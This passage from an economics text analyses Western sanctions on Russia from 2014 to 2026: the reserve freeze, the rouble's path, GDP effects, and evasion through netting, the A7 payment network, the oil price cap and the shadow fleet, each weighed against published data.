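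The dollar's share of Russian exports fell from 79.6 percent in 2013 to 55.7 percent in 2020, according to central bank figures in Shagina (2022), *Western Financial Warfare and Russia's De-dollarization Strategy*. Most of the difference went to the euro, so the two currencies' combined share fell only from 88.7 to 83.2 percent. If these shares stand in for s, with β = 0.05 and σ = 2, the cost of a cut-off by the United States alone falls by about half, from 8.3 to 4.2 percent. If Europe joins in, the cost falls only from 11.5 to 9.3 percent.

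Russia's reserves followed the same pattern. Russia sold $101 billion of US Treasury securities after new American sanctions in 2018, and the dollar's share of its reserves fell from 43 percent in 2014 to 10.9 percent at the start of 2022. According to Bloomberg's *Russia Added Yuan, Euro to Reserves Before War, Cut Dollar Share*, the dollar's share halved in 2021 alone, while the euro's share rose slightly more than the yuan's. By January 2022 Russia held 21.5 percent of its reserves in gold in its own vaults and 17.1 percent in yuan, but still had about 61 percent in the currencies of countries that would soon sanction it. BOFIT's *Russia's foreign currency and gold reserves hit record high* (2022) puts the total at about $630 billion. Roughly $69 billion of that was in dollars, and about $385 billion was in Western currencies overall.

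The location of reserves matters as well as their currency, because a freeze binds whoever holds the asset. Only 6.4 percent of Russia's reserves were in the United States, compared with 15.7 percent in Germany, 9.9 percent in France and 9.3 percent in Japan. Russia's preparations made sense if Washington acted alone, but much less sense against a coalition, which in 2022 froze more than half of the reserves.

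Some of the preparations also protected Russia less than they seemed to. In 2021 the finance minister announced that Russia's sovereign wealth fund would get rid of all its dollars, which made up about 35 percent of its investments. As The Moscow Times reported in *Russia to Ditch Dollar From $185Bln Reserve Fund*, the fund did not have to sell any dollars, because it could exchange them inside the central bank. The state's total dollar exposure would therefore stay the same.

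Gold and yuan are harder to freeze but also harder to spend. Days before the invasion, analysts at the Atlantic Council warned that moving out of dollars would not make Russia immune to sanctions. They note that yuan holdings depend on Beijing's goodwill and that Russia has had trouble selling gold in large amounts.

The risk from foreign debt can be estimated by comparing the amount due within a year to lenders under the leader's law with the reserves the target could still use. Russia's gold and yuan were worth about $243 billion at the start of 2022. A state with that much available could repay $50 billion a year for almost five years without a new loan. If $300 billion were due in the first year, it would have to find new lenders or default. Bonds also make the target dependent on European firms such as Euroclear, which settle them. Shagina describes a plan by Andrei Kostin, the head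 of the state bank VTB, to bring settlement to Russia and move the registration of large Russian companies home from offshore centres. The target date was 2024, two years after the 2022 sanctions.

Russia's alternative networks worked best for domestic payments and worst for payments abroad. In 2014 Russia created Mir, a card system to replace Visa and Mastercard, and SPFS, a messaging system to replace SWIFT. By 2021 Mir handled about a quarter of domestic card transactions, helped by a rule that people receiving welfare and other state payments must use it. SPFS had about 400 participants, most of them Russian banks and exporters, so it could seldom carry messages abroad. An analyst should therefore use a low s for payments inside Russia and a high s for payments across its borders.

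Alexei Kudrin, a former finance minister, argued in 2018 that trading in a currency as unstable as the rouble amounts to paying an extra tax for security. Households and private firms mostly continued to prefer dollars, despite the risk of sanctions.

A country may stop publishing the data needed for this kind of estimate once sanctions begin. Interfax's *Central Bank to stop disclosing data about reserve structure* (2022) reports that in March 2022 Russia suspended its regular report on how it held its reserves, to limit its exposure to sanctions.

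### Why industry and resources lower the exposure

A country that makes its own steel, food and shells needs fewer cross-border payments, trade loans and insurance policies, so foreign finance makes up a smaller part of its costs, which lowers β. Home industry also supports home banks, which can take over some of the work if foreign banks leave. This lowers s when s counts all suppliers. With the coalition's share at 84 percent, the estimate for Russia implies that foreign finance made up only about 0.2 percent of Russian costs, compared with 0.85 percent in the average country. The low figures for China in the table of six countries have a similar explanation.

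Oil, gas and other exportable resources lower β by bringing in foreign money, so the country needs to borrow less abroad. They can also lower s, because a buyer who wants the goods badly enough has a reason to set up a payment route that avoids the leader. Between 2014 and 2019, the share of trade between Russia and India in roubles and rupees rose from 6 to 30 percent, and India agreed to pay for Russian air defence systems in rupees to avoid the risk of American sanctions.

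Resources protect the seller only if it has a payment route that the cut-off doesn't block, either beforehand or soon after. In 2020, more than 83 percent of Russia's exports to China, the obvious partner for such a route, were still in euros.

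## Measuring the damage: Russia's reserves and banks since 2022

With 2019 data, Clayton and colleagues' formula implies that a complete Western cut-off would have cost Russia about 1.6 percent of its national income. After Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, the United States, Europe and their allies imposed much less than a complete cut-off, but they also froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, roughly half the total, which the formula does not account for.

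### The first month

A central bank needs reserves most in a panic. If people rush to swap roubles for dollars, the bank can hold the rouble's price by selling them dollars for as long as its dollars last. Russia's central bank sold $1 billion on the day of the invasion, a Thursday, and less on the Friday.

On Saturday, February 26, 2022, the allied governments announced that they would keep Russia's central bank from using its reserves, and the EU's rules followed on Sunday night. On Monday, the United States barred Americans from any transaction with the central bank, Russia's finance ministry or its wealth fund (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Prohibits Transactions with Central Bank of Russia and Imposes Sanctions*, 2022). The Treasury licensed certain energy transactions at the same time, so foreign buyers could keep paying for Russian oil and gas.

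That Monday the rouble fell as far as 119.50 to the dollar, 30 percent below Friday's close, according to AKIpress' *Russian central bank hikes key rate to 20%* (2022). The central bank sold no dollars because it could not freely use its dollars and euros, according to the *Statement by Bank of Russia Governor Elvira Nabiullina* (2022). It raised its policy rate, which steers interest rates across the economy, from 9.5 to 20 percent to persuade savers to keep their money in roubles. The government ordered exporters to sell 80 percent of their foreign earnings for roubles, to supply the dollars that the central bank no longer could. The authorities also stopped foreign investors from selling Russian securities, since the sellers would have turned the proceeds into dollars. Economists call such legal limits capital controls.

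Households were emptying their rouble accounts too. Nabiullina let banks ignore the fall in the value of their securities and released capital buffers worth 900 billion roubles. On March 18 she said that the central bank's support for the banks had peaked at 10 trillion roubles and that money had been returning to deposits for two weeks. The freeze could not prevent this rescue, because a central bank can create its own currency without limit. Dollar deposits were more dangerous, so the authorities banned withdrawals.

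The cut-off from SWIFT came after the worst of the panic. On March 2, the EU decided to disconnect seven banks, including VTB, Russia's second-largest, with effect from March 12, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2022). Sberbank and Gazprombank stayed connected because they handled most payments for the EU's oil and gas imports, according to DW's *EU excludes 7 Russian banks from SWIFT* (2022). By March 12, deposits had already been returning for about a week. The US Treasury issued a ban on correspondent accounts for certain banks on the day of the invasion, but it took effect only on March 26, according to the Federal Register (2022). The panic must therefore have come mainly from the war, the freeze and fear of what would follow.

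### Why the rouble came back

The rouble returned to its pre-war value within weeks and was about 30 percent above it by June. *Sanctions and the Exchange Rate* (Itskhoki and Mukhin, 2025) explains why this was not a sign that the sanctions were failing, though many commentators took it as one.

In their model, the rouble's price balances the dollars coming into Russia against the dollars Russians want. Exports and sales of reserves bring dollars in, and people want dollars to pay for imports and to hold as savings. In the first weeks, demand for dollars as savings dominated. Russian households added about $20 billion to their holdings of foreign cash, and foreigners pulled about $100 billion out of Russian bond and equity funds in February and March.

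Russia's trade surplus then grew sharply. Before the war, Russia earned about $35 billion a month from exports and spent about $30 billion on imports. Energy prices jumped, and export revenue averaged about $50 billion a month from February to June, while sanctions and the departure of foreign suppliers cut imports to $17 billion in April. The monthly surplus rose from about $5 billion to about $33 billion. At that pace, Russia would have earned back the frozen $300 billion in about nine months. The order to exporters mattered because it brought these dollars to the domestic market. Even at pre-war levels, selling 80 percent of export earnings there would have nearly covered the import bill.

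A rouble that rises because Russians cannot buy foreign goods is a sign of harm. Suppose a country earns $30 a month from exports and buys 30 foreign goods at $1 each. If sanctions halve its earnings, it can afford only 15 goods, and its currency falls until buyers want no more than that. If sanctions instead double the price of each good, it can again afford only 15. But at the old exchange rate, buyers would want fewer than 15 at the higher price, so the currency rises until they buy 15. Households lose 15 goods either way, but the exchange rate moves in opposite directions. This is a version of a result the economist Abba Lerner published in 1936. Russia faced both kinds of sanction at once, so its exchange rate mainly reflected which kind was stronger at the time.

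Itskhoki and Mukhin find that the reserve freeze by itself would have weakened the rouble by only about 3 percent. The frozen sum was roughly a year's worth of exports, so if Russia could have earned 4 percent a year on it, the permanent loss is about 4 percent of export income. The larger effect was probably indirect, because the freeze left the central bank less able to calm the panic.

The evidence for this account is better than usual because Itskhoki and Mukhin calibrated the first version of their model in 2022, when the rouble was still strong, without fitting it to the exchange rate. The model correctly predicted that the rouble would return to its pre-war level around February 2023. It also predicted that the rouble would settle near 92 to the dollar, compared with 75 before the war, and the actual figure was about 95. It missed the swings around the Wagner mercenaries' mutiny in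 the summer of 2023, and this is only one test, covering one currency over two and a half years.

They cannot fully explain why Russia escaped a banking crisis. They point to its trade and budget surpluses and to the fact that Russians did not write domestic contracts in dollars. They also suggest that the choice of sanctions may have helped, since the West restricted Russia's imports while high energy prices raised its export earnings. The West did not try to cut export revenue in the first week, so it is unknown whether doing so would have broken the banks. That uncertainty matters a great deal when using Russia's case to judge what a stronger financial leader could do.

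### Forecasts and outcomes

The forecasts of spring 2022 were much too pessimistic. The table compares them with actual growth in GDP, the total value of what an economy produces.

| Year | IMF, January 2022 (before the invasion) | World Bank, April 2022 | IMF, October 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | +2.8% | −11.2% | −3.4% | about −1.4% |
| 2023 | +2.1% | +0.6% | −2.3% | about +4.1% |
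| 2024 | | +1.3% | | about +4.3% |
| 2025 | | | | about +1.0% |
| 2026 | | | | +0.7 to +0.8% expected |

The outcomes for 2022 and 2023 are revised figures from Rosstat, the Russian statistics agency. The forecasts come from Interfax's *IMF expects Russia's GDP to fall 3.4% in 2022* (2022) and *World Bank sees Russian GDP shrinking 11.2%, investment falling 17% in 2022* (2022). bne IntelliNews' *IMF cuts Russia’s growth outlook to -8.5% in 2022* (2022) reported that in April the IMF expected GDP to fall 8.5 percent that year. The IMF assumed that further sanctions would spare energy and warned that the fall could double if they did not.

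The World Bank expected Russia's imports to fall by 35 percent and its exports by 31 percent. Imports collapsed for a few months, but export earnings rose by more than 40 percent in the first months of the war, which probably accounts for much of the forecast error.

The boldest claims came from Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and colleagues at Yale, who wrote in the summer of 2022 that sanctions and the exit of foreign firms were "catastrophically crippling" the Russian economy (Fortune, 2022). According to B4Ukraine's *Business retreats and sanctions are crippling the Russian economy*, their study found that the departing companies represented about 40 percent of Russian GDP and that domestic production had stalled. Even if the 40 percent figure was right, companies that leave a country usually leave their shops and factories behind, and new owners can run them. The Russian economy shrank by only a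 percent or two that year, so it could not have lost anything like 40 percent of its output.

### What war spending does to GDP

The gloomy forecasts were wrong, but GDP overstates how well Russia's economy did. It includes each artillery shell at the price the government pays, even though the shell doesn't raise living standards and the army soon fires it.

A hypothetical economy produces 100 units, 95 civilian and 5 military. Sanctions cut civilian output by 4 units. The government borrows to order 8 more units of weapons, which factories make using overtime and idle machines. Output is now 91 plus 13, or 104. GDP has grown by 4 percent, although households and civilian firms have about 4 percent less.

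In 2025, Russian industries linked to the war grew rapidly while the rest stagnated or declined, and federal spending rose by 13 percent in the first eleven months, according to BOFIT's *Russia’s GDP growth modest and government deficit on the rise* (2025). *Russia’s Economic Growth Slows for Third Straight Quarter* (The Moscow Times, 2025) reports that food production fell slightly in the third quarter and that textile and footwear output fell by 2.3 percent.

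The pattern was less clear by 2026. GDP was 0.2 percent lower in the first quarter than a year earlier, then 1.3 percent higher in the second and 1.0 percent higher in the third, according to Interfax's *Росстат отметил рост ВВП РФ в III квартале на 1,0%* (2026). The first quarter had three fewer working days than a year earlier and the second had three more, so about half a percent is a fair estimate of growth over the two quarters together. In the third quarter restaurants (up 5.2 percent) and shops (up 4.2 percent) outpaced manufacturing (up 2.5 percent), while mining and farming shrank, according to Vedomosti's *Потребительский спрос стал драйвером экономического роста в III квартале* (2026). Real wages were rising nearly 5 percent a year. Some of that income presumably came from army pay and arms-factory wages, but people were spending it on civilian goods.

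The strain shows more clearly in interest rates. *Russian Central Bank Holds Key Interest Rate Steady* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reported that the central bank held its policy rate at 14 percent in October 2026 because it still feared inflation. In November, the finance minister, Anton Siluanov, told parliament that the state was borrowing at 16.5 to 17 percent (Sabah, 2026).

Russia's federal deficit for the first nine months of 2026 exceeded $61 billion, 37 percent more than the government had planned for the whole year. Spending rose by 14.5 percent to over $410 billion, while oil and gas revenue fell by 17 percent. Channel 24 (2026) takes these figures from Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, which has a motive to publicize bad news about Russia. It also gives the Russian finance ministry's forecast of a full-year deficit of 3.2 percent of GDP. Many governments run larger deficits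 without trouble, but few pay 17 percent interest on what they borrow. Borrowing 3.2 percent of GDP at that rate adds about half a percent of GDP to annual interest payments.

### How much the sanctions cost

The simplest counterfactual assumes that without the war, Russia's economy would have followed the IMF's January 2022 forecast and then grown 2.1 percent a year after 2023. On that path, GDP would have been about 4 percent higher than it actually was in 2022 and 2 percent higher in 2023. The gap nearly closes in 2024, when war spending was raising output, then widens to about 1 percent in 2025 and 2.5 percent in 2026.

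The closed gap does not prove that the sanctions had stopped working, because the calculation combines the effects of the sanctions, the war, energy prices and the government's response to all three. It also depends on the assumed trend, since trend growth of 1.6 percent a year after 2023 would shrink the 2026 gap to about 1 percent.

Itskhoki and Mukhin try to isolate the effect of the sanctions. They built a monthly model of Russia and the rest of the world and set the size of each shock so that the model reproduced Russia's actual imports, exports, output, inflation, reserves and exchange rate up to September 2024. They then ran the model with one shock at a time, setting aside the changes in domestic output because these arguably reflect war spending. They estimate that the sanctions lower Russia's long-run national income, and the state's real revenue, by about 4 percent, mostly by reducing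 export revenue.

They also report that the sanctions cost Russian households the equivalent of a permanent 0.9 percent fall in consumption. This seems to be the same loss that they estimate for the period they studied, when consumption fell by 7 percent from import sanctions, 1.8 percent from export sanctions and 0.6 percent from the freeze and changes in reserves. Together these make a fall of 9.4 percent for two and a half years, which comes to about 0.9 percent a year when spread over all future years at 4 percent interest. The smaller figure therefore leaves out anything Russians lost after September 2024. But the model probably exaggerates the early fall in consumption, because households and shops had stocks of foreign goods to use up.

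The 4 percent estimate is more than twice the exposure formula's figure for a complete cut-off, mainly because the formula leaves out lost exports. The estimate is still uncertain, and because it excludes domestic output, it leaves out any production that Russia lost for lack of foreign parts.

In the model, the sanctioning side's gains from the freeze and from the restrictions on Russian imports roughly offset its losses from higher energy prices. The fall in Russian commodity exports raised consumer prices outside Russia by about 1 percent in the first months, about half of all inflation at the time.

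### The frozen reserves as a bargaining chip

A freeze can also coerce by offering the prospect that the money will be returned. Euroclear, the Belgian settlement company, holds €204 billion of the Russian state's money, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026). That is most of the roughly €260 billion frozen worldwide, which would cover Russia's federal deficit for nearly four years at the 2026 pace.

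The EU originally had to renew the freeze every six months by unanimous vote, so a single member state could have released the money. In December 2025 it agreed to keep the assets frozen indefinitely. The decision makes the threat to hold the money more credible, but it may make the promise to return it less credible. If Moscow believes that even a full withdrawal from Ukraine would bring only a one in five chance of recovering $300 billion, the offer is worth $60 billion to it, less than Russia's annual budget deficit.

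Russian assets frozen at Euroclear earned €3.6 billion in interest in the first nine months of 2026. Since July 2024, Euroclear has passed €8 billion of such income to the EU for Ukraine. Ukrainian politicians want to use the assets themselves, not just the interest, but EU officials rank this as their least favoured way to pay for support. Spending the assets would hurt Russia more, but the EU could then no longer offer to return them.

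Russia has gained bargaining leverage of its own. In May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay Russia's central bank 18.17 trillion roubles, and in July it rejected the company's appeal, as UNN's *Russia demands more than 18 trillion rubles from Europe for frozen assets* (2026) reported. President Putin later placed six Nestlé factories, more than 200 Auchan supermarkets and the Russian assets of Tarkett and Lemana Pro under "temporary administration". The Russian subsidiaries of UniCredit and Raiffeisen may be next. The direct cost to Euroclear is small, since its €162 million of provisions for Russian court claims in 2026 are less than a twentieth of its income from the frozen Russian assets. The factories and shops matter more, because their owners now have a reason to lobby European governments for a settlement.

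The central bank's reserves are still frozen, but according to Xinhua's *Most frozen assets returned to Russia* (2026), Nabiullina said in November 2026 that private Russian investors had recovered most of their assets frozen abroad, partly by exchanging them for substitute bonds.

### What Russia has given up, and what the war now costs it

In late November 2026 Russia was still at war in Ukraine, and its budget still gave priority to the fighting. Russia had not withdrawn from the territory it had taken since 2022, paid compensation or dropped its claim to the reserves. Siluanov put the number of sanctions against Russia at more than 35,000 and presented a sturdier budget to parliament as the response.

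Two episodes might look like Russian concessions to the sanctions. Russian troops left the area around Kyiv about five weeks after the invasion, but Ukrainian resistance is a far more credible explanation than the sanctions, and the rouble was already recovering. In July 2022 Russia agreed to let Ukraine export grain by sea. It wanted easier terms for its own food exports, including the return of its agricultural bank to SWIFT, and it left the deal a year later with the bank still excluded. Financial pressure may have helped to produce this limited bargain, which concerned a much smaller issue than the war.

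Russia has probably lost a larger share of its income than the average target that gave way in the cases Hufbauer and colleagues studied, yet it has conceded nothing of importance.

The better argument for the sanctions is that they made the war harder to pay for, whether or not they changed Putin's decisions. If they lowered the state's revenue by 4 percent, they cost the federal budget about $19 billion in 2026, close to a quarter of the deficit at that year's pace. With the reserves out of reach and Western lenders gone, the government has to cover the gap from its remaining savings, higher taxes and domestic loans at 17 percent. Civilian firms, whose goods and taxes sustain the army, then face those interest rates too. This damage builds up over years. Russia's economy grew by more than 4 percent in 2023 and 2024 but now grows by less than 1 percent, which leaves the government much less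 new output to divert to the war.

Three things weaken the argument without refuting it. War industries were still growing rapidly in late 2025, so the government had so far managed to shift the burden onto the rest of the economy, though those industries might have grown faster without sanctions. Part of the slowdown would have happened anyway once factories ran out of spare workers and machines. Ukrainian weapons also caused some of the damage. Nabiullina told parliament in November 2026 that drone attacks had damaged production capacity, which lowers GDP just as losing customers to sanctions does.

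Sanctions have probably taken a few percent of Russia's income and made each year of war noticeably more expensive, without yet limiting the war as much as manpower and weapons have. Most of the long-run loss comes through exports, so how much sanctions constrain Russia depends on how much oil it can still sell, at what price, and whether it can collect the money.

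## Checking for ways round: Russian payments and oil

A target that finds a way round a sanction loses only the extra cost of using it. If a Russian importer can no longer pay through New York but can pay through a small bank in Central Asia for a 3 percent fee, the sanction costs it only that fee. To estimate the damage, an analyst has to identify the substitute for each blocked channel and find out how much the substitute carries, how much it adds to the cost and who could close it.

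### Payments without New York

Russia's first way round the sanctions was to change the currencies it traded in. In 2020 it still sold most of its exports to China for euros. By 2024 Russian officials said that roubles and yuan covered more than 90 percent of trade between the two countries. Payments in those currencies bypass American and European banks.

The United States responded by threatening the Chinese banks that handled these payments. On December 22, 2023, President Biden signed an order that let the Treasury impose secondary sanctions on any foreign bank that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry, in any currency. In June 2024 the Treasury widened its definition of military industry to cover nearly everyone on its main Russian blacklist, including the largest Russian banks.

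Chinese banks reacted before the Treasury had punished any of the big ones. Chouzhou Commercial Bank in Zhejiang province, which many Russian importers relied on, stopped serving Russian customers within weeks. Larger banks refused payments or held them for weeks while they checked the goods. In March 2024 Chinese exports to Russia were about 16 percent lower than a year earlier.

The drop did not last. Over the whole of 2024, Chinese exports to Russia rose by about 4 percent, because traders found other ways to pay. Some moved to small regional banks with little dollar business to lose. In July 2025 the EU banned transactions with two such banks in Chinese towns near the Russian border.

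Others turned to netting, which removes most of the cross-border payment. Suppose a Chinese refiner owes a Russian oil company 120 million yuan, and a Russian importer owes a Chinese machine maker 100 million. The refiner pays the machine maker 100 million inside China, and the importer pays the oil company the same value in roubles inside Russia. Only the remaining 20 million yuan has to cross the border, instead of 220 million. Debts that match in size and timing are hard to find, though a large bank or a state-backed agent can find them more easily than a single firm can.

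The best-documented agent is A7, a network that the state-owned Promsvyazbank and the fugitive Moldovan businessman Ilan Shor set up in late 2024. According to the Kyiv Independent's *U.S. Treasury cracks down on Russian shadow banking network funding Iran*, A7 uses sub-agents, which are companies in third countries that falsify trade documents to make payments for sanctioned firms look like ordinary business. A7 claimed to have processed about $91.5 billion by January 2026, roughly 13 percent of Russia's foreign trade in 2025.

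A7 has an interest in exaggerating. The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor’s Russia-linked A7 payment network* (2026) gives a much smaller figure for the sub-agents, just over $17 billion from January 2025 to June 2026. Some of the difference could be payments that A7 settled in other ways, but nobody outside the network has shown that those payments took place.

The network also has its own stablecoin, A7A5, a digital token whose issuer promises to keep it worth one rouble. An importer can buy tokens with roubles, swap them on a crypto exchange for tokens tied to the dollar, and use those to pay abroad. *Crypto Sanctions* (2026), by the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, puts A7A5's volume at $93.3 billion in less than a year. That overstates the trade behind it, since a token that changes hands five times counts five times. The figure also probably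 overlaps with A7's $91.5 billion, so the two shouldn't be added together. Grinex, an exchange created around the same time as the token, processed at least $4.76 billion in 2025.

A7 still relies partly on the Western financial hub. *The US imposes sanctions on Russian financial network A7* (Zaikova, 2026) cites a Financial Times investigation that traced more than $6.9 billion through international banks such as Citigroup and Standard Chartered, with at least 200 shell companies as intermediaries. American and British authorities can therefore stop some of these payments if the banks learn to recognise them, though shell companies are cheap to replace.

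Nobody has published a reliable average for what these detours cost. Russian importers have reported agents' fees of a few percent. If A7's figures for its share are right, Russia's foreign trade is about $700 billion a year, so each extra 1 percent in payment costs across all of it would come to $7 billion. Russia as a country would lose somewhat less, because part of the fee stays with the state bank behind A7.

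### One cargo under the price cap

An oil exporter needs tankers and insurance as well as a way to collect payment. When the EU's oil sanctions began in December 2022, Western companies supplied many of the tankers and much of the insurance. To avoid an oil shortage, the EU and the G7 (the group of large Western economies and Japan) chose a price cap instead of a complete ban on those services. Western companies may ship or insure Russian oil only if it sells at or below a set price.

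The cap started at $60 a barrel. The EU lowered it to $47.60, as The Maritime Executive's *EU, UK, and Australia Launch New Sanctions for Russian Energy and Tankers* (2025) reported, and then to $44.10 in February 2026. By August, Urals, Russia's main export grade, was selling for $69.90 on average, according to *August 2026 monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden and Levi, 2026), written for the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a Finnish think tank. The analysis puts Russia's average production cost at about $15 a barrel.

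The table shows the options for an exporter with a million barrels of Urals in August. The extra $10 a barrel for a non-Western tanker is invented, and the table ignores taxes and ordinary freight.

| Option | Sale price | Extra shipping cost | Left after production cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the oil in the ground | none | none | $0 |
| Obey the cap and use a Western tanker | $44.1 million | none | $29.1 million |
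| Use a non-Western tanker at the market price | $69.9 million | $10 million | $44.9 million |
| Use a Western tanker and lie about the price | $69.9 million | none | $54.9 million |

If Western tankers were the only ones available and nobody lied, the cap would work as intended. The exporter would prefer $29.1 million to nothing, so the oil would keep flowing, and Russia would lose $25.8 million on the cargo. But an exporter with another tanker will use it whenever the extra cost is below $25.80 a barrel, the gap between the market price and the cap. At October's average price of $101.70, the gap was $57.60. The incentive to evade the cap is therefore strongest when oil is expensive, which is also when sanctioning governments most fear losing supply.

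Traders can lie about the price because insurers and shipowners usually do not see it and rely on the trader's declaration. Most Russian crude passes through opaque trading firms in places such as the United Arab Emirates and Hong Kong. In August, tankers owned or insured in the G7 and allied countries carried 34 percent of Russia's crude exports, although the average price of Urals was 58 percent above the cap. Some of those cargoes may have been exempt or unusually cheap, but it is hard to believe that most were.

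Wickenden and Levi estimate that full compliance in August would have cut Russia's oil export revenue by 15 percent, or €1.7 billion, compared with no compliance. A strictly enforced cap of $30, with lower caps on refined products, would have cut it by 26 percent. Both figures are probably too high, because their model uses the observed share of oil on Western tankers, and strict enforcement would push more oil on to other ships.

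### The shadow fleet and the discount

In August 2026, 311 tankers carried Russian oil, and 150 of them belonged to the shadow fleet, which operates without Western owners or insurers. About half of the 150 were at least twenty years old. Forty-five were flying false flags, and 14 of these had also carried Iranian oil, so Iran and Russia share some tankers.

Western governments respond by blacklisting the ships, which keeps them out of Western ports and away from Western services. Britain has listed more than 600 and the EU more than 670. Yet blacklisted tankers still carried 60 percent of Russia's seaborne oil in October, because Chinese and Indian ports continue to receive them (Gândul, 2026, citing CREA's figures). CREA's analysts credit the blacklists with moving some Russian crude back to Western-linked tankers. These tankers' share was 27 percent in November 2025, according to *November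 2025 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Raghunandan and Katinas, 2025), and rose to 34 percent by the following August. The price cap can therefore apply to more of the oil, provided that somebody checks the price.

Smaller countries can also disrupt the shadow fleet. Many of its tankers sailed under Cameroon's flag, some with papers from a fraudulent registry using the country's name. Cameroon has been removing ships from its registry, and the number of its tankers in the Russian trade fell from 140 in February to 83 at the end of August. Russia has responded by using its own flag. In October, 62 Russian-flagged tankers carried 47 percent of the shadow fleet's oil, up from 20 ships and 6 percent a year earlier. A navy can board a ship with a false flag fairly safely, since no state protects it, but boarding a Russian one risks a confrontation with Russia.

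The discount on Russian crude is the clearest measure of what these obstacles cost. In August, Urals sold for $22 a barrel less than Brent, the international benchmark. Before the war the gap was usually a few dollars, so the sanctions cost the exporter something like $20 million on a million-barrel cargo. Russia exports about 215 million tonnes of crude a year, or 1.6 billion barrels, so a discount of that size on all of it would cost around $30 billion. The true figure must be lower, because the grade Russia ships from its Pacific coast sells at better prices, part of the gap pays for the longer voyage to India, and some of it goes to traders and shipowners who may themselves be Russian.

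### Rosneft and Lukoil

In October 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on two sellers, Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's largest oil producers, and gave everyone else until November 21 to wind down business with them. Indian refiners that borrow in dollars or sell fuel to the West now had a lot to lose. In December, India's imports of Russian oil fell by 29 percent to their lowest level since the price cap began, according to Oil Review's *Експорт викопного палива росії у грудні 2025 року* (2026).

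In the same month, China's seaborne imports of Russian crude rose by 23 percent. Oil & Gas Advancement (2025) also names three new sellers, the trading companies RusExport, MorExport and NNK, which together shipped almost a million barrels a day in October 2025, more than an eighth of Russia's exports of crude and fuel.

The Vadinar refinery in India shows how sanctioning a buyer can backfire. In October 2025, after the EU and Britain had blacklisted it, the refinery increased its purchases from Russia by 32 percent (Katinas and Raghunandan 2025). It bought all its crude from Russia in the first eight months of 2026, up from 81 percent in 2025. Rosneft's 49 percent stake in the company that runs the refinery helps to explain this, but the blacklisting also left the refinery with less Western business to lose.

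CREA's figure for Russia's income from fossil fuels fell to €489 million a day in November 2025, the lowest since the invasion. It is hard to say how much of the fall the American sanctions caused, because income had already reached a low in October and was only 1 percent lower in November. Kommersant, a Russian business newspaper, attributed a 34 percent year-on-year fall in the state's oil and gas income for November to cheaper oil worldwide, the discount and a strong rouble (Kommersant's *Нефтегазовые доходы не дотянули до базы* (2025)).

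Over the longer period, lower prices reduced Russia's oil income more than lower volumes did. In the year to February 24, 2026, Russia earned €85.5 billion from crude exports, 18 percent less than in the year before, on volumes that were 6 percent lower, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite 2025 drop, Russian oil exports still exceed pre-war levels, report shows* (2026). The average price must therefore have fallen by about 13 percent. Russia still exported 6 percent more crude than before the invasion. Its income from all fossil fuels was 27 percent below the pre-invasion level, according to Lidovky.cz's *Vývoz ruské ropy je vyšší než před invazí*. In September 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that sanctions had cut Russia's oil revenues by 90 percent. That may be true of sales to Europe, but Russia's total oil revenues fell far less.

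### The reversal of 2026

Within days of the anniversary, the war between the United States, Israel and Iran stopped much of the tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. Urals crude had averaged $44.59 a barrel in February 2026, almost exactly the price cap. It reached $94.87 in April, fell to $63.52 in June and rose to $101.46 in October, according to Russian economy ministry data in Vedomosti's *Бюджет получил в октябре самые высокие нефтегазовые доходы за полтора года* (2026).

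The United States loosened its own sanctions to ease the shortage. Quinn Emanuel's *OFAC Expands Temporary Authorization for Delivery of Russian Oil* (2026) explains that the Treasury permitted deliveries of Russian oil to India in early March, and on March 12 extended the permission to all destinations for oil already at sea. The Treasury later renewed the licence until mid-June. A target that sells something the whole world needs can thus get sanctions relief because of an event unrelated to its behaviour.

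CREA estimates that higher prices brought Russia an extra €31 billion from seaborne exports in the first six months of the crisis. Russia's fossil fuel revenue reached €754 million a day in October, the highest since December 2022, although export volumes had hardly changed from September, according to Daily Excelsior's *India's Russian oil imports touch record EUR 6.4 billion in October* (2026).

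The discount on Russian oil is a better guide to the sanctions' effect than revenue. Low revenue in late 2025 did not prove that the sanctions were hurting Russia, and revenue on this scale does not prove that they had stopped costing it anything. The discount, too, seems to have shrunk. Brent futures settled at $105.80 on October 15, only about $4 above the month's average for Urals. Comparing one day's price with a monthly average is rough, but it suggests that buyers who are short of oil stop demanding much of a discount for the risk of handling Russia's.

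From January to October, the Russian state's oil and gas income was 6.44 trillion roubles, 14.1 percent less than a year earlier. The drop is not necessarily due to sanctions. In Prime's *Минфин* (2026), the finance ministry attributes it to a lower average exchange rate for the dollar and higher fuel subsidies. Russia pays its oil companies to hold down fuel prices at home when they could earn more abroad, and deducts these payments from its oil and gas income.

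The subsidies explain most of the gap, because they rose by at least 0.75 trillion roubles while the income fell by about 1.06 trillion. Based on the totals in Interfax's *Нефтяники в ноябре получили по демпферу 405,9 млрд руб* (2026), the state paid out about 1.64 trillion roubles from January to October, compared with 0.88 trillion in the whole of 2025. Expensive oil caused these payments. They left the state less for the war, but the money went to Russian companies and motorists, so it was not lost to Russia.

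The gap was closing anyway. The budget's oil and gas income in November was 45 percent higher than a year before, which reduced the shortfall for the year so far to 10 percent, according to Kommersant's *Нефтегазовые доходы бюджета в ноябре резко выросли* (2026). Kommersant attributes the remaining shortfall to low prices in January and February. The improvement may not last, because Urals fell to $70.82 in November and the December taxes depend on that price.

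### Chips and machine tools

Western governments also ban the sale of goods that Russia's arms factories need, such as computer chips and metal-cutting machine tools. The ban is usually evaded through a trading company in a third country, perhaps Turkey or Hong Kong. The company orders a machine from the maker, declares itself the final user and sells the machine on to an importer in Russia. A manufacturer that checks only its first customer will not notice the resale.

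Trade statistics can reveal such rerouting. EU exports to Kyrgyzstan grew from about €250 million in 2021 to more than €2 billion in 2023, far more than its small economy could plausibly absorb. Over the same period, EU exports to Russia fell by about €50 billion. Kyrgyzstan could therefore have replaced at most a few percent of the lost trade, but even that share would matter if it consisted of chips Russia needed.

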